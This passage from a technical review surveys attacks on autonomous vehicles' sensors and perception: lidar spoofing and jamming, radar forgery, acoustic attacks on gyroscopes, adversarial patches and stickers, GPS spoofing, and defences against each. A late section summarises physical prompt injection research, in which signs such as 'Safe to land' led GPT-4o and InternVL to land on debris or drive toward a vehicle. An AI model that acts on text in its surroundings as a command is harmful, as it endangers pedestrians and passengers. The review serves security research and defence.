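An attacker can project a picture of a pedestrian or road sign onto the road or a wall. The camera records it correctly, but software that judges depth from a flat image may mistake it for a solid object. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues (2020) deceived a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, an add-on driver-assistance camera, with images that appeared for only a fraction of a second. Other researchers have projected images directly onto the camera lens. Sunlight washes out a projection, so darkness helps the attacker here too. The picture can be ordinary, unlike the patterns in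 the next section, which attackers optimise against a particular model.

Sound can blur a camera's image by interfering with its stabilisation. Some cameras contain motion sensors that detect shaking and a stabiliser that shifts the lens or the image to compensate. If sound makes the sensors register shaking when the camera is steady, the stabiliser still compensates and blurs the picture.

### Lidar: ghost objects

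A basic lidar receiver treats any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives while it is measuring as an echo. A pulse takes one microsecond to reach an object 150 metres away and return, so delaying a counterfeit pulse by a tenth of a microsecond moves the resulting point 15 metres farther away.

In the first published attack on a lidar, in 2015, the attacker's equipment recorded the lidar's pulses and sent them back. The false points could appear only in the direction of that equipment and no closer than it. Later attackers worked out a unit's fixed firing schedule in advance, so they could time each pulse to put a false point where they wanted it.

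For years, most researchers tested lidar spoofing on a single model, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, improved the spoofing equipment's optics and electronics and placed more than 6,000 false points in the VLP-16's data from up to 10 metres away. Earlier attacks had managed about 200. A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 points, so an attacker could now fake a complete car instead of relying on software to mistake a small cluster of points for one.

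They then tried other lidars and found that the VLP-16 was the only one of seven on which they could draw a shape of their choice. The slightly newer VLP-32c fires two lasers at once. The attacker's beam is too wide to hit one receiver without the other, so false points always come in pairs at the same distance.

Most newer lidars vary their firing times at random, a feature manufacturers introduced to stop nearby units from interfering with each other. An attacker who cannot predict the next pulse cannot choose how far away the false points appear, so they scatter. The typical error ranged from 1.5 metres on one model to 110 metres on another. The Hesai XT32 instead uses pulse fingerprinting, which sends two pulses for each measurement and accepts an echo only if the gap between them matches, and only 113 false points got through.

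Sato and colleagues simulated how random timing would affect the software that finds objects in the point cloud. Five detectors trained on one dataset reported the ghost car 80% to 100% of the time without random timing, and 16% to 34% of the time on average with it. But a detector trained on another dataset, nuScenes, still reported the ghost car every time. It could recognise a vehicle from as few as ten points, which helps it find real cars but also makes it easy to fool.

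False points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position, because localisation software matches the point cloud against a map or earlier scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes such an attack. Here too the attacker must know the lidar's scan pattern, and randomly timed pulses are an effective defence.

### Lidar: hidden objects

Hiding a real object is more dangerous than adding a false one if the vehicle then drives into the real object. Many lidars discard echoes from very close range, where measurements are unreliable. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, exploited this by moving an object's points into the discarded zone. They made a pedestrian walking in front of a stopped vehicle disappear from the lidar's data. The effect weakened with distance in tests of up to 10 metres. The attacker must also predict when the lidar will fire, so random timing defeats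 the method.

Sato and colleagues found a cruder method that needs no prediction. They fired pulses at the lidar faster than it fired its own, so that every measurement received an interfering pulse. The points on a real object jumped to random distances and its shape disappeared. In an outdoor test, five cars went undetected for more than ten seconds. The method worked on most units with random timing but removed only about 2% of the points on the XT32, which uses fingerprinting. It also had little effect on one Ouster model, but only because the researchers could not get laser diodes that matched its unusual wavelength.

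Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a lidar by its infrared light and follows it automatically (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). They tested it on a lidar carried by a human-driven car approaching at up to 60 kilometres an hour, starting the attack from about 110 metres away. The attack hid a pedestrian standing beside the lane in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance at 60 kilometres an hour, excluding reaction time. In a separate test at up to 5 kilometres an hour, a vehicle controlled by open-source driving software hit an inflatable car that it had stopped for when there was no attack.

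The setting suited the attacker because the road was straight and flat, the team knew the lidar's height, and the device tracked only one lidar. A robotaxi with several lidars would be harder to attack, although the team expects that several devices working together could target them all.

### Making lidar harder to deceive

Pulse fingerprinting is also vulnerable because the lidar has to accept small errors in the gap between its two pulses. If an attacker's pulses arrive closer together than that margin, some pair will always match. Firing this fast overheats the laser and weakens its pulses, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues avoided this by firing rapidly only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In stationary tests on two lidar models with fingerprinting, they removed 96% to 100% of the points in the target area, compared with at most 20% for continuous firing.

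Results on the road were less clear. At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack hid the pedestrian in all measurements at 40 metres or more, but in only half of those between 20 and 30 metres. The attack may have caused few of the misses at that closer range, because the software detected the pedestrian there only 49% of the time without an attack.

Adding more pulses would make the fingerprint harder to match, but it would also increase the laser power reaching people's eyes. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, keep two pulses and vary their relative strength as well as the gap between them. Both pulses travel the same path and weaken equally, so the ratio of their strengths stays the same. An attacker would have to match both the ratio and the gap. In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away,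 the method preserved 73% of the measurements during an attack, whereas all were lost without it. Nonaka and colleagues applied the strength check afterwards to recorded data, so the chip has yet to do it in real time. The method also does not stop an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses.

Another approach is to recover the real echo after the attack. A lidar records how the returning light varies over time and normally keeps only the strongest peak, but the real echo is often still there as a weaker one. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to find it. Many modern lidars measure in several directions at once, which helps the network distinguish the attack from the real echoes. The attacker's wide beam produces the same pattern of pulses in every receiver,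 while the real echoes differ because they come from different objects.

The network recovered 92% of hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30 kilometres an hour. It needs a lidar that outputs the full recording, and the team had to develop one with a manufacturer. The same laboratory at Keio University in Japan worked on the two defences and on the pulse-flooding attacks used to test them, so no outside team has yet tried to break them.

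### Radar: forged echoes

Suppose a vehicle's radar sends out a tone that rises by 10 megahertz every microsecond. The echo from a car 30 metres ahead returns after 0.2 microseconds, when the outgoing tone is 2 megahertz higher than the echo, and the radar converts that difference into a distance. If a counterfeit tone arrives 0.4 microseconds after the real one left, the difference is 4 megahertz and the radar computes a distance of 60 metres. A counterfeit tone can also make the radar compute a false speed.

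An attacker has a power advantage over a radar because the attacker's signal travels only one way, while the radar's signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back. Doubling the distance cuts the attacker's signal to a quarter of its strength and an ordinary echo to a sixteenth. With enough power, the attacker can saturate or jam the receiver.

Timing is much harder, because an error of one microsecond moves the ghost by 150 metres. To place a ghost nearer than the transmitter, the attacker must predict when the next tone will begin. Radar also measures the direction a signal comes from, so a simple transmitter can put ghosts only along the line between itself and the victim.

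Yan, Xu and Liu (2016), in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, jammed the radar of a stationary Tesla Model S, and the object ahead vanished from the car's display. They also used forged signals to change an object's apparent distance. *MadRadar* (2024), from Duke University, describes a device that works out an unknown radar's signal from its transmissions, then adds, moves or hides objects in the radar's readings. A radar can make this harder by randomly changing its signal faster than the attacker can learn it, but it can still be jammed.

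### Motion sensors: sound

A typical accelerometer contains a microscopic weight on springs. When the vehicle accelerates, the weight lags behind, and a circuit measures how far it has moved. A gyroscope keeps a similar weight vibrating and measures how rotation pushes it sideways. Any weight on springs has a resonant frequency, at which gentle pushes build up into a large movement, as with a child on a swing. Sound at that frequency can push the weight in the same way.

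Son and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, tested 15 gyroscope models and found that sound disturbed seven. They then made a drone crash by playing sound from a small speaker mounted on it. They calculated that a very loud source could do the same from about 40 metres, but did not demonstrate this in flight.

Two years later, Trippel and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, showed that sound could control a sensor's output as well as disrupt it. Three-quarters of the 20 accelerometer models they tested gave false readings under the right sound. The team could control the output of many of them, and made one sensor's readings trace out the word "WALNUT". They exploited the overloaded amplifiers and imperfect filters described at the start of this section. They also used a smartphone's own speaker to fool its accelerometer and steer a toy car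 controlled by tilting the phone.

The longest range Xiao and colleagues found in any such demonstration is 7.7 metres. An attacker needs to know the sensor's resonant frequency, which differs between models, and usually needs a bulky amplifier. Even then, sound may not bring a drone down. A drone cannot respond to very rapid changes, so its flight controls ignore most false vibrations faster than about five cycles a second. Aliasing makes sound more dangerous because it can turn a rapid vibration into a slow one that the controls follow. A constant gyroscope error is worse because it accumulates in the heading. For example, a false turn of 2 degrees a second becomes an error of 20 degrees after ten seconds.

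Better filters and amplifiers would block much of this interference. So would sampling at irregular intervals, which prevents a steady tone from producing a steady error. Manufacturers can also put sound-absorbing material around the sensor. One tone is unlikely to disturb two motion sensors with different resonant frequencies, but fitting a second sensor adds cost and requires changes to the circuit board and flight software. Xiao and colleagues suggest building several weights with different resonant frequencies into a single accelerometer.

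### The sensors compared

The distances below are the longest in the demonstrations described above, which took place under very different conditions. Most of the countermeasures reduce the risk but do not remove it.

| Sensor and method | Effect | Distance shown | Main obstacle | Hardware countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, bright light | Part or all of the image is lost | A few metres with an LED, over 10 metres with a laser | Keeping the beam on the lens; daylight | Extra cameras with overlapping views |
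| Camera, flickering light | Stripes, or images that are too dark or too bright | Strongest at short range | No control over which object is affected | Global shutter; simultaneous exposures |
| Lidar, timed pulses | Ghost objects or missing ones | About 10 metres for detailed shapes | Predicting when the lidar will fire | Random timing; pulse fingerprinting |
| Lidar, flood of pulses | Real objects disappear | About 110 metres | Aiming at a moving lidar | Fingerprints that also vary pulse strength |
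| Radar, forged signals | Ghost, displaced or missing objects | Short range, on a stationary car | Matching the signal and its timing | Randomly varied signals |
| Gyroscope or accelerometer, sound | False turning, tilt or acceleration | 7.7 metres | Finding the resonant frequency; loudness | Better filters; sound insulation; irregular sampling |

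## What are adversarial examples?

Adversarial examples are inputs altered on purpose to mislead a model. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they made image-recognition networks mislabel pictures by altering them so slightly that the difference was hard to see.

### A precise definition

An image classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. It then gives a probability to each label it can output. Its loss measures how wrong it is, and is usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. For a picture of a stop sign, a classifier that gives "stop sign" a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights,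 while an attacker increases it by changing only the image.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as an optimisation problem. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that will

maximise L(x + δ, y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

L is the loss, and ε is the most that any one number may change. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and a change of up to 16 on that scale looks like faint noise or goes unnoticed.

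The limit on δ is a proxy for the requirement that a person would still see the same thing. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes that requirement in its definition: the model's label changes while a human's label stays the same. Read loosely, this definition also covers a bright sticker on a road sign, which exceeds any sensible limit on δ but would not confuse a driver.

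### One step or many

An attacker who knows the model can find a good δ with very little computation. During training, software calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The same calculation can show how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used only the sign of that gradient:

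x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker brightens or darkens each pixel by the full ε, choosing whichever would raise the loss. With a fairly large ε of a quarter of the brightness range, the method made one network misread 89.4% of images of handwritten digits.

The gradient is accurate only near the original image, so a single large step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recalculated the gradient after each one:

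next x′ = clip(x′ + α · sign(gradient of L at x′))

Here α is the small step, and "clip" moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

Mądry and colleagues start the repeated method from random points within the limit and call it projected gradient descent. For each of several test images, they ran it from 100,000 starting points and got similar final losses. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would rarely find a much worse perturbation, although one could still exist. They also used the method to train more resistant models.

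### Why small changes add up

A simple model shows where the weakness comes from. Suppose it multiplies each of its 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "speed limit". A picture of a stop sign scores 0.5.

The attacker may change each input by 0.01. They lower every input with a positive weight and raise every input with a negative one, so each change reduces the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Together, the 1,000 changes reduce the score by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the model classifies the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

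If each input still changes by 0.01 but a coin toss decides the direction, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The net change is typically 0.001 times the square root of 1,000, or about 0.03, and the score stays close to 0.5. A tester who tried a billion random patterns would almost certainly never see the label change.

The gap widens with the size of the image, because the shift from a chosen perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the shift from a random one grows only with the square root of that number. A chosen perturbation has about 32 times the effect of a random one with 1,000 inputs, and 1,000 times the effect with a million.

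Random noise is therefore a poor test of whether a model can resist an attacker. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while changes chosen to fool the model left none, though they were about one-sixteenth as large. Training on noise does not help much. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images with random noise of the same size as their attack still misread 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits. Rain, dust and electronic noise have no particular alignment with a model's weights, so a good record in bad weather is weak evidence that a vehicle's vision would withstand an attack.

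Researchers disagree about how far this arithmetic explains the behaviour of deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks are markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear case still shows why random testing fails, but it probably doesn't fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks.

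An attacker without access to a model can build adversarial examples on a substitute, because examples that fool one model often fool others. Such black-box attacks succeed less often than attacks built on the target model itself. Szegedy and colleagues made examples that always fooled one small network, and five other models misclassified between 3% and 38% of them.

### Getting through a real camera

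All of this assumes that the attacker can input a file directly into the model. Someone attacking a car or drone has to place the pattern in the physical world and rely on the vehicle's camera to photograph it.

Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing altered images on an office printer and photographing the pages with a phone, roughly straight on and in normal indoor light. With the one-step method and a limit of 16, the model labelled 36% of the photographed images correctly, compared with 80% for photographs of the unaltered versions. A more refined attack, which took many steps towards an unlikely label, was much less effective on photographs. It cut accuracy to 1% on the digital files but only to 60% on the photographs, compared with 71% for unaltered images. Printing and photography disturb the exact pixel values that fine perturbations depend on.

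Movement can also weaken the attack. In the linear example, the attack works because each change matches the sign of one weight. If the camera moves slightly, the pattern lands on different pixels, which have different weights. When neighbouring weights vary irregularly, the pattern then works no better than a random one, and its effect drops from 1.0 towards 0.03. Changes in distance also shrink or enlarge the pattern, and changes in light alter its colours.

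Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the changes into the optimisation. Instead of looking for a pattern that works on one image, they looked for the one that works best on average over a whole range of viewing conditions:

maximise the average over t of [log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · difference between t(x′) and t(x)]

Each t is one set of conditions, such as angle, distance and brightness, and t(x′) is how the altered object looks under them. P is the probability the model gives the attacker's chosen label. The last term penalises visible changes, and λ sets how heavily. At each step the software draws a random batch of conditions, calculates how the object would look under each, and adjusts the pattern in the direction that helps most on average. Over many steps, details that work from only one angle cancel out,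 leaving those that work from most angles.

They used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it a rifle, a target picked at random. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 and a turtle in only 2. A baseball meant to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59. The wider the range of conditions a perturbation must work in, the larger it has to be, so a pattern meant to work from every side of a road in any light will tend to be visible.

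### Adversarial patches

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a visible change instead of a hidden one. They optimised a small, brightly coloured picture over many background images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. When they placed a printed copy on a table next to a banana, the classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. A photograph of a real toaster, inserted in the same way, was much less effective.

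Their explanation is that a classifier has to choose one label for the whole picture, so it learns to pick the most striking object, and the patch is more striking to the model than any real object. The tabletop result came from a white-box attack, in which they optimised the patch against the same model they were testing. A phone app whose model they had not optimised against was fooled only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

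An attacker therefore needs no access to a vehicle's camera and no knowledge of what else will be in view. One person could design a patch and others could print it. Brown and colleagues also doubted that patches need to be subtle, because nobody checks most of the images such a model processes, and a passer-by might mistake the patch for art.

### The altered stop sign

The best-known physical attack comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), presented at a computer vision conference in 2018. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They optimised the pattern using photographs of signs in real conditions and simulated changes, and confined it to patches that resembled graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring. An extra term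 in the optimisation favoured printable colours.

The stickers succeeded in all the stationary tests, at 15 combinations of distance and angle up to 12 metres away. The team then filmed with a phone while driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph, and the classifier gave the wrong speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second classifier, trained on mostly German signs, did so in 87.5%. This consistency matters because a vehicle would probably combine several frames before acting, so one misread frame would make little difference.

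These figures measure how often a classifier misread a cropped image of a sign, not how often a car would miss a stop sign. The team built both classifiers and had full knowledge of them, and the first could recognize only 17 kinds of sign. They also cropped every frame to the sign by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the attack's success rate against the first classifier fell to about 70%. A vehicle needs an object detector to find the sign before it can read it. Another paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reached the conclusion in its title.

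Eykholt's group soon reported a stronger version of its attack that worked on a detector. Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Talk Proposal*, described stop signs that a standard detector misidentified as other objects, and a printed T-shirt that made it classify the wearer as a bird with 98% confidence. They conceded that an attacker could simply knock the stop sign over. But a missing sign also affects human drivers and someone will probably report it, while stickers that resemble graffiti could stay up for months.

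### Patterns too faint to notice

For years, physical attackers seemed to have to choose between a pattern that was hard to see and one that still worked once a camera had captured it. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) tried to make one that did both in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*.

Gradient methods depend on calculating how a change in the file affects the loss, but an attacker cannot calculate a gradient through a printer and a camera. Earlier teams simulated the distortions that printing and photographing cause. Xu and colleagues instead printed the current images at every step, photographed the page and fed the photograph to the model to get the true loss. They then calculated the next change as if the printer and camera had altered nothing. This gives only a crude estimate of the size of each pixel's effect, but the gradient sign methods use only the direction,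 which should usually be right because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph.

They tested six images in 113 printouts, using an office laser printer and an iPhone. The classifier recognised five of the six unaltered images, both as files and as photographs. They then allowed changes of at most 4 on the 255-point scale, or about 1.6%. After the ordinary repeated attack, the classifier recognised none of the files but still recognised three of the photographs. With the new method, it recognised none of the photographs at that limit and two at a limit of 2.

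The test was small and favourable to the attack, using six images photographed from nearly the same position. The team left changes of angle and light to future work, though these had forced earlier attackers to use larger patterns. They also inferred whether people could see the alterations from the size of those alterations, rather than asking volunteers. The attacker needs the model itself and must be able to photograph the pattern after every adjustment. The experiment shows that printing and photography alone do not protect a model from faint patterns, but it doesn't show that such a pattern would fool a passing car.

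In a driving simulator, the same team altered a piece of street art in 20 scenes. Changes of at most 8 cut a common detection score, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, from 43% to 4%. The detector reported 110 objects that were not there, up from 15, and missed 436 real ones, up from 306. Brown and colleagues had expected a patch not to affect detection in the rest of the scene, but here it evidently did.

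### Text that a model treats as a command

Some newer robots and experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and written instructions and answers in words, such as "stop" or "proceed". Ordinary software then carries out the answer. The model can treat text in the scene as part of its instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and an attacker can do it using only a sign in the camera's view.

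Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested it on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5. Holding up a sign often failed. With pedestrians on a crossing, one driving system correctly stayed still when shown "Proceed", but obeyed the same word when its colours were changed slightly. The team therefore had another language model suggest short phrases, tried them on the target, and searched for the combination of wording and colours that worked best across many images. This is a black-box attack because it uses only the model's answers, but the attacker needs to know the instructions the vehicle's makers gave the model.

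The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, the team added the sign digitally to images they had not used to design it. For the last task, they printed the sign and photographed it with the camera of a small robot car with another robot car in its way.

| Task and attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
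|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof: land on the unsafe one | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone seeking a police car: pick a civilian car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving system: take a wrong action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car: proceed, sign on the car ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car: proceed, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

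InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even with no sign present, so its figures overstate the sign's effect. In the driving task, the sign made that answer only 18 percentage points more common. GPT-4o rarely made this mistake without a sign but was much easier to mislead with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading ability. If they are right, a more capable model is not necessarily safer. Both models are now old, and current ones may respond differently.

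The team also ran complete simulated flights. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. With a sign reading "Safe to land" on the roof full of debris, it landed there in 92% of runs.

In its written explanation for one robot-car test, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but recommended moving forward anyway because the sign suggested that this was safe. It perceived the scene correctly but gave the sign's text too much weight. Unlike in the stop-sign attack, where the model misread the sign, GPT-4o read this sign correctly. A person would have read it the same way but would not have taken it as an order.

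Wording mattered more than appearance. In the roof task, signs with the best colours but poor wording worked 6% of the time on GPT-4o, signs with good wording in plain colours worked 26% of the time, and signs with both good wording and the best colours worked 73% of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the driving task, so bystanders might not understand them. Because plain lettering is sometimes enough, an innocent sign could conceivably cause the same error.

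Other researchers have applied the idea to household and industrial robots. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) studies text in a robot's surroundings that gets it to do things its safety training should make it refuse, such as harming people or destroying objects. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studies notices and labels aimed at teams of robots, but the researchers fed the text straight to the language models instead of having a camera read it. They treat their success rates as an upper bound because a real robot would misread some of the signs. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) extends the attack to robots that handle objects.

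A designer can't make a vehicle's model ignore all text, because the vehicle has to read road signs and sometimes a handwritten board held up by a road worker. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction works in a private home, where the robot's owners are known, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task. A separate check that cannot read text, such as lidar, might also help, because it would still detect a car a few metres ahead regardless of any sign on it.

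## Do these attacks work on whole vehicles?

Most of the experiments described so far measured whether an attack changed the output of one sensor or one model. The vehicle goes wrong only if the rest of its software fails to correct the error. Suppose a detector runs ten times a second and a patch makes it miss a pedestrian in 70% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten frames of a second is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so a tracker that keeps objects in memory for a second would rarely lose the pedestrian.

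*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three attacks against four popular detectors, with tracking, planning and control included. Attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still fail to change what the vehicle did, according to the summary in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026).

### Following an error through the system

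Zhang, Luo and colleagues, who reviewed 121 papers (see the first section), drew a graph for each kind of attack. Each point is an attack, an error in one component, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Each arrow is labeled with the condition under which one point leads to the next. For example, a false object in the lidar data enters the vehicle's combined list of objects only if the vehicle gives lidar more weight than its other sensors. If any condition along a route fails, the attack can't cause a crash by that route.

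Whether an error can continue depends largely on three attributes:

- Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error.
- Continuity is how reliably the error recurs from one frame to the next.
- Distance is how far from the vehicle the error takes effect.

The team rated these roughly, mostly as low, medium or high, and applied a set of rules. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium rating for continuity. Braking and collisions require an error close to the vehicle. Tracking can raise continuity from medium to high, because a tracker fills the gaps between detections of a false object just as it does for a real one.

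These ratings are expert judgements. Two people drew each graph separately and then settled their differences, and 15 researchers each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% found the graphs correct or largely correct on every measure, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handled uncertainty. The graphs show where an attack could fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

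Researchers had tested only 4 of the review's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against sensor fusion, so the other 55 may or may not work on a vehicle that combines sensors. Some teams have designed attacks specifically against fusion. One made an object that both camera and lidar fail to detect, and another placed false lidar points where they would outweigh the camera data. Khan and colleagues, who reviewed 48 studies, also found little real-world testing and warn that attackers are beginning to exploit the fusion logic.

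Even a test with several connected models can leave out details that matter. Earlier researchers attacked a neural network that Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, uses to predict movement. Apollo uses that network only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, and it may make no prediction at all for an object that is hardly moving. One published attack made a parked car seem about to move, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo would never have made the prediction the attack depends on.

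### A ghost car, near and far

The most direct way to cause hard braking with lidar spoofing is to put a ghost car just in front of the victim. This is difficult because nearby objects return many points. A car 1.8 metres wide spans about 15 degrees of the lidar's view at 7 metres and about 3 degrees at 30 metres, and it returns roughly 18 times as many points at 7 metres. When *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) fed recorded spoofing data into Apollo, Apollo detected none of it as an obstacle.

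Attackers then looked for weaknesses in the detection software that would let them use fewer points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) aimed to fake a car 5 to 8 metres ahead, and notes that such a fake makes a fast-moving car brake hard in Apollo's simulator. Even with better equipment, Sato's team could make a complete car appear on only one lidar, an older model.

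A more distant ghost needs fewer points, and trajectory prediction can still make the victim brake for it. Suppose the victim is travelling at 15 metres a second, and the ghost is 30 metres ahead in the next lane, moving at 5 metres a second and drifting towards the victim's lane at 1 metre a second. If both movements continue, the victim will close the 30-metre gap in three seconds, by which time the ghost will have moved 3 metres sideways into its path. The predictor predicts this collision, so the planner brakes hard immediately.

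For this to work, the ghost has to last for many frames and move smoothly, and lidar has to outweigh a camera that shows an empty road. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider existing spoofing techniques good enough to meet the first two conditions, but they did not test this approach. Whether it works probably depends on which lidar the vehicle uses, because random timing scatters the false points and would tend to make a ghost jump about or break up.

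The team did test three other routes on recorded driving data by inserting errors directly into the software. In one test, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the system to predict where the car was going. In another, they delayed the lidar data by one second, which caused a detector that combines camera and lidar data to miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Neither error required the attacker to control an object's exact position.

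### When false GPS takes over

Engineers had generally expected sensor fusion to protect self-driving cars against GPS spoofing. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested this on Apollo's localisation software in *Drift with Devil*. The software uses a Kalman filter to combine GPS and motion-sensor readings with a position found by matching lidar scans to a map. GPS readings arrive once a second and lidar positions five times a second.

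They first used a four-minute recording of a real drive to calculate how far the most effective false GPS readings could shift the estimated position in ten seconds. In 76% of the ten-second windows, the shift was less than the 0.9 metres needed to take a car off a local road. With artificial data free of sensor noise, it never exceeded 8 centimetres. The filter would have discarded a large error, so the first false reading could move the estimate by only about 6 centimetres. Lidar then corrected most of that shift before the next false reading arrived.

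In 14% of the windows, however, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. The filter's own check for bad data contributed to this. It discards a measurement when

residual² / (P + R) > 3.841

where P and R are again the variances of the prediction and the measurement. Suppose P + R is 0.2 square metres for the lidar position. If false GPS has shifted the estimate by half a metre, the correct lidar reading scores 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25, so the filter accepts it and moves the estimate back. If the shift reaches one metre, the same correct reading scores 5 and the filter discards it. The false GPS then has no competition and can move the estimate as far as the attacker likes. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

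The filter gives more weight to GPS when its own uncertainty is high and the lidar position is also uncertain, so spoofing tends to take hold at those moments. Ordinary sensor noise creates them, and an attacker outside the car cannot see them directly. The attack, called FusionRipper, therefore has two stages. The attacker first follows the car and applies a small, constant GPS error, which normally has little effect. If the car starts to drift towards a lane line, the filter is probably vulnerable, and the attacker rapidly increases the error. The car then steers in the opposite direction to the error, as the yacht did in the Texas experiment.

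Shen and colleagues simulated the attack on six recordings of real drives. It succeeded within two minutes from at least 97% of starting points when the goal was to take the car off the road, and from at least 91.3% when the goal was to put it into the oncoming lane. It usually took about half a minute. On the recording where they tested the two stages separately, each stage alone took the car off the road at most about 14% of the time, compared with 98% for both together.

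Those rates are for the best attack settings on each recording, which a real attacker would not know in advance. When the team chose the settings using other recordings from the same vehicle, the average rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. The rehearsal took an average of 42 simulated 90-second trips, with each attempt stopped before the car went far off course.

The team did not spoof a real car. They assumed the attacker could track the victim to within centimetres and control its GPS readings almost exactly. They ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. Apollo was the only production-grade system they could obtain, so the results may not apply to Waymo or other companies with different software.

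Five years later, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, repeated the FusionRipper attack on Apollo's localisation software with deliberately large timing and position errors. It took the car off the road in 59.5% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in 45.5%. Their own version, which starts when the car is accelerating or cruising, succeeded in 82% and 73.5% of attempts, respectively. They found that the filter relied more on GPS as acceleration increased, so an attacker could time the attack by watching the car move. Their comparison was designed to show an improvement, and FusionRipper's lower rates may partly reflect how they set it up. Even so, the lower rates suggest that the original figures of over 90% were close to a best case for the attacker.

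Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also made a real vehicle running Apollo hit the kerb. The vehicle was a small test platform travelling at 1 to 4 metres a second on a closed road. They inserted the false GPS data in software because transmitting it would have been illegal. The test showed that the vehicle's controls would follow a false position into a collision, but not that an attacker in another car could deliver the necessary signals by radio.

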